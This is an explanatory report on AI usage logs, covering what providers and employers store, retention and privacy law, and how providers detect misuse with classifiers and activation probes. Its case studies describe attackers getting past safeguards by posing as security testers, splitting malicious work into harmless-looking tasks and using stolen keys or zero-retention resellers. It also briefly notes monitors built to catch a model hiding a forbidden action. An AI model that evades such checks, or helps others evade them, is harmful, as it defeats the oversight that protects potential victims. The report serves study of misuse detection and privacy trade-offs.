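# Monitoring AI usage logs for misuse while respecting user privacy and labour rights

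## What do AI usage logs contain, and who can read them?

An AI usage log is the stored record of one person's use of an AI system such as ChatGPT or Claude. It contains prompts, replies, files, account details, times and the actions the system took in other software. The provider, which runs the model and receives the prompts, keeps these logs and searches them for signs that someone is using the system to do harm. Employers can often read their staff's logs too, usually for different reasons. Privacy law governs both practices, and in much of Europe labour law also gives employees' elected representatives a say in what the employer does.

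### What one exchange leaves behind

Suppose an employee asks a chatbot to help word an email to a manager about a new diagnosis, and attaches a letter from the hospital. The record includes the request, the letter and the reply. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) lists other data that the company collects, including the account holder's name, date of birth and payment details, the people the user interacts with on the service, the time of each request, the browser, device identifiers, the IP address, and a rough location worked out from the IP address.

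Some of the text in a log may come from neither the user nor the model. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, distinguish between what users type and what the system retrieves on its own from databases, connected services and live sources. The model retrieves this material through tool calls, which are instructions to other software. A ten-word prompt can retrieve a whole email thread, so the log may contain sentences the employee never wrote, about people who have never used the chatbot.

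The provider then runs classifiers on the exchange. These are automatic systems that score text for a given kind of content. In its developer documentation, OpenAI describes "abuse monitoring logs" that can hold prompts and responses together with the classifiers' outputs.

Lawyers and engineers usually divide log data into content (the words, files and images) and metadata (facts about the exchange, such as who, when and from which device). The audit log that Anthropic offers Enterprise customers is a typical example of metadata. Each entry records a time, a person, a type of event, an IP address and a device, and an export covers the previous 180 days. Anthropic leaves out the titles and text of chats and includes only an identifier for each.

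Metadata can still reveal content, however. That same audit log records when a conversation is renamed and includes the new name, so an employee who retitles a chat "appeal against my warning" has put content into the metadata. OpenAI counts classifier scores as metadata derived from content, but someone who saw a high score in a category such as self-harm would learn what the conversation was about without reading any of it.

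### What the provider and the employer look for

Misuse monitoring means searching prompts, replies or account activity for forbidden or dangerous use. OpenAI tells European users that it may monitor any content on its platforms to prevent fraud, illegal activity and misuse. Catastrophic misuse, a much narrower category, is the use of AI to help cause mass casualties or very large damage, mainly through biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks. A flag is a mark that a classifier puts on a conversation or account for closer review, after which a person or a second system may examine the text.

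Employers mostly worry about other risks. ULC Legal's *ChatGPT at work* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies under Slovak law, opens with staff who paste a draft contract, a customer list, an applicant's CV or financial results into a public tool. The firm also warns about employees passing wrong answers on to clients and using AI privately during working hours.

The products on sale match these concerns. Anthropic's Compliance API lets an employer's software collect data about its staff's use of Claude, and Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* lists dozens of security firms that connect to it. Nightfall AI looks for health data, payment data, passwords and source code in chats and uploads. Harmonic Security breaks down AI use by team, department and location. Hadrius archives conversations for financial firms that are legally required to keep records. The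 vendors repeatedly mention "sensitive-data exposure" and "policy violations" in their descriptions. These aims are legitimate, but an argument for searching logs to stop a biological attack does not justify searching them to find out which department uses the chatbot most.

### A private account in a browser

If the employee sends the request about the diagnosis from a private ChatGPT account, OpenAI stores the exchange and the employer's administrators have no access to it. Under OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a saved chat stays in the account until the user deletes it. The chat then disappears from view immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has already removed the identifying details or has security or legal reasons to keep the chat longer. OpenAI may keep a copy of a "temporary" chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes.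 If the hospital letter is in the account's file library, deleting the chat does not delete the letter.

Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* also sets deletion within 30 days as the default for private accounts. If the user allows training on their chats, the company may keep them in de-identified form for up to five years. If its automated systems flag a chat as breaking its rules, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. A score can therefore outlast the chat by five years, during which nobody can check the flag against the text.

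Provider staff and others can read some of this material. OpenAI reserves the right to share user interaction data with authorities, industry peers or other third parties to prevent illegal activity or protect the public, among other reasons. Anthropic studies conversations in bulk with a system called Clio. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, employees who use Clio for research see only general patterns, but a separate safety version produces results that the company can link to individual accounts and that a small number of authorised staff can view.

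Courts can override the deletion periods. Mireshghallah and Li recount that in May 2025 a US federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve consumer chats even after users had deleted them, because of a lawsuit by the *New York Times*. That duty ended in September 2025, but until then OpenAI had to keep chats it had promised to delete.

An employer may also be able to see some of what happens in a private account. OpenAI may tell an organisation that somebody has opened an account with one of the organisation's email addresses. If the organisation then claims its internet domain, it may take over management of the account, and OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* warns that the administrator may gain access to the data in it. If the employer owns the laptop, it may also be able to monitor use there with software that does not need the provider's log. Bay, another firm in Anthropic's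 directory, advertises real-time visibility of Claude in browsers and on the customer's machines.

### A company account

When an employee signs in with a company account, the provider stores the exchange but the employer controls it. Depending on the configuration and local law, administrators of a managed ChatGPT account may be able to view, export, audit, retain and delete prompts, uploaded files, replies and conversation history, along with sign-in activity and device information. On the Enterprise plan, only the workspace owner can create credentials with the most sensitive permissions, so ordinary IT administrators do not have those permissions by default. OpenAI keeps chats until someone deletes them, but Enterprise owners can set a retention period of at least 90 days.

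Employees could easily have outdated information about who can read and control their conversations. In its 2025 response to the newspaper's demands, OpenAI told customers of ChatGPT Team, since renamed ChatGPT Business, that each end user controlled whether conversations were retained. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, recorded a change to OpenAI's business privacy terms in late May 2026. The old wording allowed only end users to view their conversations, while the new wording lets administrators view, export and delete them. OpenAI's help page on data sharing in ChatGPT Business describes a workspace where each user "has their own chat history and chooses what to share". That accurately describes what colleagues can see, but it is a poor guide to what an administrator can see.

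Anthropic gives comparable powers to a customer's "Primary Owner", the person who manages the account for the organisation. Anthropic tells staff in *Who owns and manages the data of my team?* that this person can request exports containing their conversations, uploaded files and usage patterns. Enterprise customers can also use the Compliance API to retrieve chats, files and projects and, in a test version, whole sessions with Anthropic's coding and office agents, including tool calls. Some of the connected products also collect past activity. Forcepoint, for example, loads it as soon as a customer installs its connector, so an employer who starts monitoring in June may read what staff wrote in March.

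Deletion by the employee has only a partial effect here. As Anthropic's *Retrieve and delete chats, files, and projects* explains, the messages and attachments go, but the employer's interface still lists the chat, with an empty name and the time of deletion. Any copy that the employer exported earlier sits in the employer's own archive, beyond the reach of the delete button. On the provider's side, flagged chats from company accounts fall under the same limits as private ones, two years for the text and seven for the scores, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*

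### A company application built on a provider's interface

Many employers build their own tools, such as a staff helpdesk, that send prompts to a model through an application programming interface (API). Employees don't need an account with the provider to use them. If the request about the diagnosis goes into such a helpdesk, both the employer and the provider may log it. The employer's developers decide what the application records and for how long, and the provider's deletion period doesn't apply to those records. The provider can typically identify the employer's access key but not the employee's name, unless the application passes the name on or the prompt contains it.

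By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs of API traffic for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to prevent harm. It may also store "application state", the data a feature needs to work. One common interface keeps this data for 30 days by default, and another keeps it until the customer deletes the conversation. Anthropic deletes API prompts and replies within 30 days, with exceptions for enforcing its rules, meeting legal duties, and services where the customer sets a longer period. Its Compliance API does not give API customers conversation content, so an employer can read what staff asked the helpdesk only if it recorded the conversations itself.

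A customer may get a model through a cloud company that resells it. Microsoft, for example, stores abuse monitoring data in the geography the customer has chosen, even when the processing happens elsewhere.

### Zero data retention and its exceptions

Some customers, including hospitals and banks, do not want the provider to keep any log. Under a zero data retention contract, the provider does not store prompts and replies after answering. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible API customers that it will not retain this data after processing a request and that its personnel will not have access to it. Customers need prior approval, and private users are not eligible.

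OpenAI can store some data even when a customer has zero data retention. If a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse in an image, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review, because US law requires it to report such material. Several API features also store data despite the setting. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for a given customer and model, with written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep content its classifiers flag, and people may read it.

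Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required 30 days' retention for the company's most capable models, which it calls Mythos-class, even for organisations that previously had zero retention. Anthropic says this is because some attacks become visible only across many requests. By default, no employee can read the retained text. After a flag, a small group of approved reviewers can read it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

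OpenAI has taken the opposite commercial approach to Anthropic, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) pointed out in August. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing automatically searches related conversations while the text stays in storage that the customer controls, and sends OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. Both companies accept that a safety system may need to look across conversations, but they differ over where the text should be stored and whether the provider's staff may ever open it.

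### The legal vocabulary

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which means any information about an identifiable person. ULC Legal reminds employers that a prompt with the name removed is still personal data if the remaining details identify the person. Pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name and the key is kept separately, are also personal data.

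The controller decides why and how to use the data, and the processor handles it on the controller's behalf. For personal ChatGPT accounts in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, the controller is OpenAI Ireland Limited. For company accounts, the employer is normally the controller of what its staff type, and the provider is its processor. A provider can also have both roles within one service. Anthropic describes itself as a processor for the use of company accounts, and as a controller for some of the personal information it collects in providing them.

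A controller needs a legal ground for each use of personal data, such as consent, a contract or a legal obligation. For misuse monitoring, OpenAI relies on legal obligation where it has one and otherwise mainly on legitimate interests. The legitimate interests ground allows processing that is needed for a real interest, unless the person's own interests or rights outweigh it. Health data and trade union membership are "special categories" of data, and the controller must meet a further condition to use them.

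Three principles limit what the controller may do. Purpose limitation bars it from collecting data for one purpose and using them for an incompatible one. Data minimisation limits it to the data it needs for that purpose. Proportionality requires a measure to suit its aim, intrude no more than necessary, and achieve enough to justify the intrusion.

Labour law adds another party, the works council, which employees in countries such as Germany and Austria elect to represent them in dealings with their employer. It is distinct from a trade union, which workers join as members. On some subjects a works council has a right of co-determination, which means the employer cannot go ahead until the council agrees or an arbitration body decides. A labour court in Hamburg has ruled on whether that right extends to ChatGPT when staff use private accounts.

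A company's log may contain both an email about a diagnosis and a conversation in which two colleagues draft an invitation to a union meeting. The AI provider's log, among many millions of other entries, may include one from a person working out how to poison a city's water. Every entry has the same format, with a time, an account and some text, so a person or program has to examine the text to tell the entries apart.

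## How do providers search prompts for misuse?

Providers automate most of the search for misuse. One check covers every exchange while the model is answering, and a second check, which uses more computing power, re-examines the exchanges that the first one flagged. Other systems compare an exchange with earlier activity on the account. An employee may then read the text, and the provider may warn the user, block the answer or close the account.

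### The check while the model answers

The first check runs on every prompt, whether it's an email about a diagnosis or a question about a city's water, so it has to use little compute. Providers use two kinds of classifier for this check.

A text classifier is usually a second language model that reads the prompt and the reply and scores them against a written policy. Anthropic's original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used two classifiers, one to read what the user sent and one to read the reply as it appeared. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written description of harmful and permissible content, and added a large amount of harmless text to reduce false alarms.

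An activation probe works from the numbers inside the model instead of the text. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and for each token it computes thousands of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that has learned which patterns in those numbers go with harmful content. The simplest version is a weighted sum:

p = σ(w·a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights learned in training, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The result, p, is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful.

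Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built a probe at Anthropic to detect requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe reuses numbers that the model has already computed, so it adds almost no computation, whereas a text classifier has to process the conversation a second time. The probe also smooths its scores so that one stray word cannot trigger it. In live use, it does this by carrying a single number forward from each token to the next.

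Providers can run this kind of check without storing a log. OpenAI, for example, runs automatic checks on individual exchanges even for customers with zero data retention.

### A probe compared with text monitors

In November 2026 Reflection AI published a direct comparison of the two methods, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a probe on the activations of the company's own model, Beam. Cyber misuse is difficult to classify because a security team and an intruder may both ask for help scanning a network. The probe is more elaborate than a weighted sum because it keeps a running summary of the conversation, so each token's score also depends on earlier messages.

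The training set contained 52,387 conversations in which a model worked through tasks with software tools. Of these, 27,994 came from deployment, 17,212 from an automated system that played an attacker, and 7,181 from outside vendors. A language model divided each conversation into chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation, and labelled each one harmful or harmless. This produced just over a million chunks, a little under a quarter of them harmful.

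The researchers then set the probe's threshold to flag at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a separate tuning set. On 6,282 new conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks and flagged 5.44% of the harmless conversations, slightly above the target. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model used as a text monitor, caught 72.7% of the harmful chunks at the equivalent setting.

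This result probably overstates the advantage of probes in general. The probe specialised in cyber misuse, while Kimi K3 had only a prompt explaining the policy and one attempt at each chunk. The test labels also came from the same automated process as the training labels, which favoured the probe because it had been trained to match that process's judgements. The researchers left chunks out of the scoring when the process failed to produce a definite label. Those are presumably the chunks where a security team's work looks most like an intruder's.

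The text monitors did better than the probe in some other tests. Of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged about 18 (0.56%) and Kimi K3 flagged one. The conditions differed, because Kimi K3 scored whole sessions and had its own threshold for them. On short, isolated requests, the probe caught slightly more of the harmful ones (78.7% against 75.5%) but flagged almost twice as many of the harmless ones (5.73% against 2.93%).

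Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks that had succeeded against Beam. With the probe running, the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so the replay does not show how the probe would perform against someone adapting to it.

The probe slowed Beam less when it had its own graphics processor (GPU). Beam ran on four GPUs. With the probe on a fifth GPU and 64 people using the system at once, throughput, the amount of text produced per second, fell by 0.6%, but output per GPU fell by about 20% because of the added GPU. When the probe shared one of the original four, throughput fell by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

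The probe's training data affect users' privacy as much as its scores do. More than half of the training conversations came from deployment, and the deployment conversations in the test set were harder to classify than the staged attacks. Adding deployment and vendor data improved the probe's coverage beyond those staged attacks. A provider therefore has a reason to keep real conversations for training, even if the finished probe can run without a log. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* generally ruled out training on users' conversations, but it allowed Anthropic to use flagged ones to train models for its Trust and Safety team.

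### The second check

Providers can also combine the two kinds of classifier. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built, the probe scores every exchange. If the score passes a threshold, a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, evaluates the reply together with the prompt. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the text classifier at 0.45. If that score is too high, the system stops the answer.

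Anthropic tested this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025, in a "shadow" deployment that ran alongside the live service. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier for a second check, and the full system marked 0.05% for refusal. The 2025 system had refused 0.38% of traffic.

These figures count all refusals, including correct ones, though they are often read as false-positive rates. Even if every refusal had been a mistake, the newer system would have wrongly refused only about one harmless exchange in 2,000.

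Most of the improvement since 2025 also came from changes other than the probe. Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.073% for their own build of the older two-classifier design, and rates of 0.038% and 0.036% for two intermediate designs without a probe. The final system refused slightly more than those two, but it added only 3.5% as much computation as the older design did. It was also harder to defeat. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it and found one serious weakness, but exploiting it did not produce detailed answers to all eight test questions.

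Microsoft researchers used the same two-step method to look for chatbot behaviour that might make users emotionally dependent, such as claiming to have feelings (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*). A simple classifier screened every reply and passed likely cases to a language model acting as a judge. On WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the screening cut the number of calls to the judge by 97.1%. On labelled test data, the two-step system was correct in 86% of its detections, compared with 80% for the judge alone, but it found slightly fewer of the real cases.

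Akpinar and colleagues scored only the chatbot's replies, partly to reduce the need to label sensitive text written by users. That makes sense when the harm comes from the chatbot's behaviour, but a provider looking for someone planning an attack must also check the user's prompts.

Anthropic also now runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activations into readable text, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The research mainly aims to detect misbehaviour by the model itself, such as attempts to cover up a forbidden action, rather than harmful plans by a user.

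Lindsey's reasons for this work are still relevant to misuse monitoring. Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so a monitor that reads their written reasoning may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra is also harder to monitor. The effect is probably smaller for misuse by users, because their requests still appear in the prompts.

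### The account's history

Some misuse is hard to recognise in any single exchange. OpenAI gives the examples of people who repeatedly probe its safeguards or coordinate across several accounts. Anthropic said attackers had also taken over business customers' login credentials, which was difficult to detect without monitoring traffic (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). Searching such an account brings up the innocent customer's conversations as well as the attacker's.

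At this stage, automated systems read prompts and replies across requests, sessions and sometimes accounts. Providers say they keep logs mainly because these systems need the earlier text. Anthropic keeps conversations with its most capable models for at least 30 days, and can keep a conversation longer if it is part of a safety investigation or the law requires it.

A provider can also study many accounts in aggregate, as Anthropic does with Clio, to find patterns no one had thought to look for.

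### Human reading

Reviewers need a way to decide which flagged conversations to read first. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduced one that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction for Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then records whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the case, along with a one-sentence reason. This takes little extra compute because the conversation is still in the model's working memory.

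With Claude Fable 5, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful and 94% of those it labelled high priority. These percentages measure agreement between two automated systems, so they don't measure how much misuse both missed. Zhang and colleagues also report that the method found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

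A false-positive rate of 1% would be too high for a system that refused to answer every prompt it flagged, but it is easier to accept when the system only queues flagged conversations for review. If reviewers can dismiss obvious mistakes from the one-sentence reason alone, they might also read fewer users' conversations in full.

Who can read users' prompts and replies depends on the provider and the contract. Anthropic lets only its approved reviewers read flagged material from its most capable models, while OpenAI excludes API customers' prompts and replies from human review only under particular arrangements. Anthropic's two-year and seven-year limits for flagged chats apply once its automated systems flag a chat, even if a person later decides the flag was wrong.

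### Warnings, blocks and bans

The first or second check can block a reply before anyone has read the conversation, so a chemistry student with a harmless question may get no answer. Mistakes are more disruptive with agents, because one false flag can interrupt hours of legitimate work. Alfano and colleagues therefore set their threshold by the share of whole conversations flagged. They also trained the probe to distinguish a harmful request from the reply to it. If the model refuses or offers harmless help, the score should fall again so the reply can go through.

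A provider can also act against an account without any of its staff reading the text. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI can decide whether enforcement is necessary from an alert's category and severity alone. The customer can look up the full alert in its own systems and appeal, and it may choose to send OpenAI the relevant information to support its case. A wrongly accused customer may therefore have to give up some of the confidentiality it was paying for.

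Providers also report some flagged users to the police. Anthropic uses flagged outputs to improve its models, so one person's flagged conversation may affect the answers that other users get. For example, it changes how it trains the models or adjusts the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation.

### Different rules for business customers

Business customers have been able to negotiate much of this. Anthropic's 30-day rule of June 2026 caused trouble for banks, hospitals and law firms that wanted its most capable models but could not let the company store their data. According to Willing, Microsoft and other companies restricted their staff's use of the models.

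Anthropic relented at the beginning of September, when *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls. The company had worked on it with more than 100 customers and planned to introduce it in phases from the autumn. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention.

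In late November, Anthropic's *API and data retention* still applied the 30-day rule to six models, including Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and the newer Fable 5.2, unless Anthropic expressly authorised an exception. The September offer is presumably such an exception for the customers who qualify. Other organisations with zero retention can switch on 30-day storage for a single workspace, so an employee's prompts might be stored in one project and not in another.

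Zero retention also means something different at each company. Anthropic may keep prompts and replies for up to two years if its automated systems flag the conversation, even when the customer has a zero-retention contract. OpenAI's standard exception is narrower, covering images that may show child sexual abuse. OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a customer and apply either "Safety Retention", which allows its staff to read flagged content, or "Private Retention", which keeps content in encrypted logs and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise.

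The main arrangements for sensitive business data compare as follows.

| Arrangement | What is kept for monitoring | Where | Who can read it after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | Flagged content | With OpenAI | OpenAI reviewers |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | Flagged content and a sample of requests | With OpenAI, in encrypted form | Nobody at OpenAI, unless the law requires it |
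| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Content from related requests | With the customer | The customer; OpenAI sees only category and severity |
| Anthropic, most capable models by default | All prompts and replies, for at least 30 days | With Anthropic or the cloud company | A small group of approved reviewers |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Activity data | In the customer's cloud storage | People chosen by the customer |

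Google and Microsoft also sell access to other companies' models. When a customer uses the version of Claude that Google manages on its own cloud, Google is the data processor and its retention rules apply. When the customer uses Claude through Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic is the processor. Two employers may therefore offer their staff the same model under different rules on storage and review.

When providers move the data to the customer, the customer also takes on some of the monitoring. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that flags under the new system go to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads them. Security managers at regulated firms will have to find people to deal with the alerts. OpenAI also makes customers with zero retention responsible for making sure their users follow its rules.

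The employer may already have a lot of material to search. Enterprise customers can use Anthropic's Compliance API to retrieve agent sessions, including those on employees' own machines, and Anthropic stores these transcripts for six years by default. If one of these systems mistakenly flags the employee's questions about a diagnosis, a colleague from the security department may open the conversation instead of a stranger at the AI company, so the employer may learn more about the employee even though the provider learns less.

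## How much does detecting catastrophic misuse depend on keeping logs?

Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that some misuse can be detected only by comparing many requests. How far that justifies keeping logs depends on the task. A provider can refuse a single dangerous request without storing anything. It needs some memory of earlier requests to recognise a harmful project that someone has divided into harmless-looking steps. It also needs a record to work out, after an attack, what the attacker did and who the victims were.

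### Stopping one dangerous answer

A live classifier needs only the exchange it is scoring. The probe that Alfano and colleagues built keeps a running summary of fixed size, which a provider could discard once the conversation ends. An API request also normally includes the earlier turns of the conversation, because the model does not store them. A check without a log can therefore follow a plan through forty messages, but not into a new conversation or another account.

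In May 2026 Anthropic found a researcher using Claude to plan bird flu experiments from a country where the company does not offer its service. The plan involved introducing mutations associated with adaptation to mammals and airborne spread, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Over several weeks the researcher exchanged thousands of messages, but only with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to the company's weakest class of models. The classifiers on its stronger models block this kind of work. Anthropic estimates that the weaker models gave mainly clerical help.

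Anthropic does not explain how it found the researcher. But the same live checks on the older models would probably have blocked the project early on, without any logs. The case is better evidence about which models need strict classifiers than about how long to keep conversations.

Live checks do worse when the same work can serve a good or a bad purpose. In another of Anthropic's cases, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The application proposed weakening the virus by finding and deleting a gene that helps it evade the immune system. The classifiers didn't block the work because it focused on weakening the virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

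The whole job took about an hour, so even keeping logs for a long time would have helped only afterwards. Most of the warning signs Anthropic lists concern the account rather than the text, such as a randomly generated email address, anonymising infrastructure, and logins through proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used.

Logs don't always show what a person intends. Anthropic's classifiers let through most of the work on two projects on venoms and toxins, because the company had designed them to stop novices from obtaining known biological weapons. One researcher told Claude to keep the identities of the toxins vague in progress reports, which is suspicious but doesn't prove that the researcher meant harm. Anthropic concludes that it should offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has vetted.

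### Recognising a project split into harmless pieces

The best-known example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and that a few of the intrusions succeeded.

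The attackers' software divided each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a stolen password, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Each job looked legitimate on its own. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while the humans mainly chose targets and approved the major steps.

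Checking single messages was not enough here. Anthropic reports that "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection, but it does not specify whether the trigger was the volume of requests or their content. The difference matters for privacy because a provider can measure volume by counting each account's requests, without storing any text. At its peak the campaign sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second, and a provider could notice that rate from the count alone. However, many legitimate business applications also send requests that fast, so the provider would need some information about content to tell the two apart.

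Later attackers also hid their aims by dividing up the work. An Iranian operator used free accounts in 16 separate organisations to build spyware aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the operator split the work into smaller tasks across later sessions. A group in northern Yemen also split up its work while developing guidance software for rockets and missiles. The live checks blocked many of its requests but missed others. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why the test had failed.

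Attackers often keep their own records between sessions. A Chinese-speaking group that targeted roughly fifty organisations saved its target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions so that each new session could resume the campaign. A provider that discards every exchange would have a less complete record of such a campaign than the attacker. But an attacker who reloads all the saved material into each session also gives a live classifier more to detect.

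Stolen credentials make misuse harder to detect, because the requests appear to come from a legitimate customer. In spring 2026 a single French-speaking activist spent a month attacking European political parties, media and think tanks, using only stolen API keys. The activist's software switched between keys to blend in with the owners' normal traffic. The activist broke into at least 14 of the 42 targets. In a separate campaign, criminals used one victim's key for about three weeks. A provider can notice such an intruder only if it has some record of how the customer normally behaves.

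In its August 2026 risk report (reviewed by the blog ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic wrote that it had seen attackers use compromised accounts against the customers who owned them, and that it had caught several only by examining multiple requests together.

Other misuse involves many accounts that each do very little. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic's system for studying conversations in bulk uncovered a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. A single request from that network would have looked like ordinary copywriting. The analysis is cheap, at an estimated $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, but it works only on conversations that the provider holds. To protect privacy, the system also discards groups of conversations that come from only a few accounts, so the standard version is better suited to finding a spam network than a lone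 attacker.

### Reconstructing an attack afterwards

After detecting the espionage campaign, Anthropic spent ten days mapping it. The company banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. If it had kept no prompts, it could still have closed the first suspicious account, but working out whom to warn would have been much harder.

Prevention and investigation were more clearly separate in a biological case from May 2026. A live classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain that can last for months. The project aimed to alter how the virus spreads and evades the immune system. Anthropic says its classifier blocked every exchange associated with these requests. The company then investigated further because of the subject and because the work was due to take place at a military research institute.

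The investigation uncovered a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform routed its traffic through the United States and used a zero data retention service to hide the content. Its developers also used Claude through resellers and fake accounts whose data was retained. Anthropic presumably learned so much about the platform from those accounts, since Claude wrote much of the later code that diverted biology prompts to more permissive models.

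Closing the accounts had a limited effect. The operator regained access within days, and the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners that offered zero retention.

Outsiders sometimes notice an operation before the provider does. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the researchers behind the All Eyes on Wagner project. Their reporting helped start the company's internal review of the account and independently confirmed who was involved. Logs can therefore help even when the automated search has missed something, provided the tip arrives before the provider deletes them.

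### How much memory, and for how long?

The activity in these cases lasted from about an hour (the orthopoxvirus application) to a month (the activist with stolen keys), and the bird flu project ran for several weeks. Keeping logs for 30 days would cover most of this activity. But the cases do not establish that 30 days is the right length, because providers found them with the logs they happened to have, and slower campaigns are less likely to appear in the published record.

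Keeping logs for longer also means keeping more irrelevant material. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian team that was building software for armed drones. The team had created the accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 but did not start the drone project until mid-May. Eight of the accounts did only ordinary freelance work.

Some kinds of detection work without the full text. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. A count of blocked requests would reveal many of these attempts. But the provider needs the text or a good summary of it to recognise a weapons project from harmless-looking coding tasks, and usually needs the text itself to reconstruct which organisations an attacker broke into. A provider could therefore keep counts and classifier scores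 for longer than conversations, although the scores also reveal something about users.

### What the providers choose to publish

All these cases come from companies reporting on their own successes. Anthropic says its examples "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. The reports leave out misuse that nobody noticed, so they cannot show what share of misuse the providers catch. Another Anthropic analysis draws on 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic says it found them through a combination of automated safeguards and investigations, but that does not show how many it would have missed without stored logs.

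Anthropic also has an interest in defending its own policy. It published the chikungunya and bird flu cases about three months after introducing its 30-day retention rule, and argued in the same report that it needed retention to offer its models safely in biology. OpenAI provides some independent support for this argument. When it announced a product built around zero retention, it agreed that harmful intentions often become clear only when a system views several interactions together.

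The evidence on mass-casualty attacks is indirect. Anthropic's biological cases show that people can hide sensitive research from a provider and that logs sometimes help uncover it, but none of them involves a provider stopping a biological attack. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists in these cases intended harm, or that the cases are signs of an imminent threat.

### Why rare misuse exposes so many innocent people

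Suppose a provider handles 100 million conversations a day and 10 of them are dangerous. Its classifier detects 93% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. The share of flags that are correct is

dr / (dr + f(1 − r))

where r is the share of conversations that are dangerous, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. Here r is one in 10 million, so only about one flag in 11,000 is correct. A second check then keeps 95% of the true flags and 0.1% of the false ones.

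| Conversations per day | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10 | About 100 million |
| Flagged by the first check | About 9 | About 100,000 |
| Still flagged after the second check | About 9 | About 100 |

After both checks, about one flag in twelve is correct. A team of reviewers could manage the resulting queue, but most of the people whose conversations they read would be innocent.

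The number of false flags depends almost entirely on the number of harmless conversations. If dangerous conversations fell from 10 a day to one, the first check would still wrongly flag about 100,000 harmless ones a day. As misuse becomes rarer, the provider therefore exposes more innocent people for each dangerous user it finds.

These figures are optimistic in two ways. First, they combine a detection rate similar to that of Alfano and colleagues' probe with false flags on only 0.1% of harmless conversations, but Alfano and colleagues set the probe's threshold to allow up to 5%. At 5%, the first check would produce five million false flags a day. The false-flag rate on ordinary traffic would probably be lower, because they set the threshold using deliberately difficult conversations.

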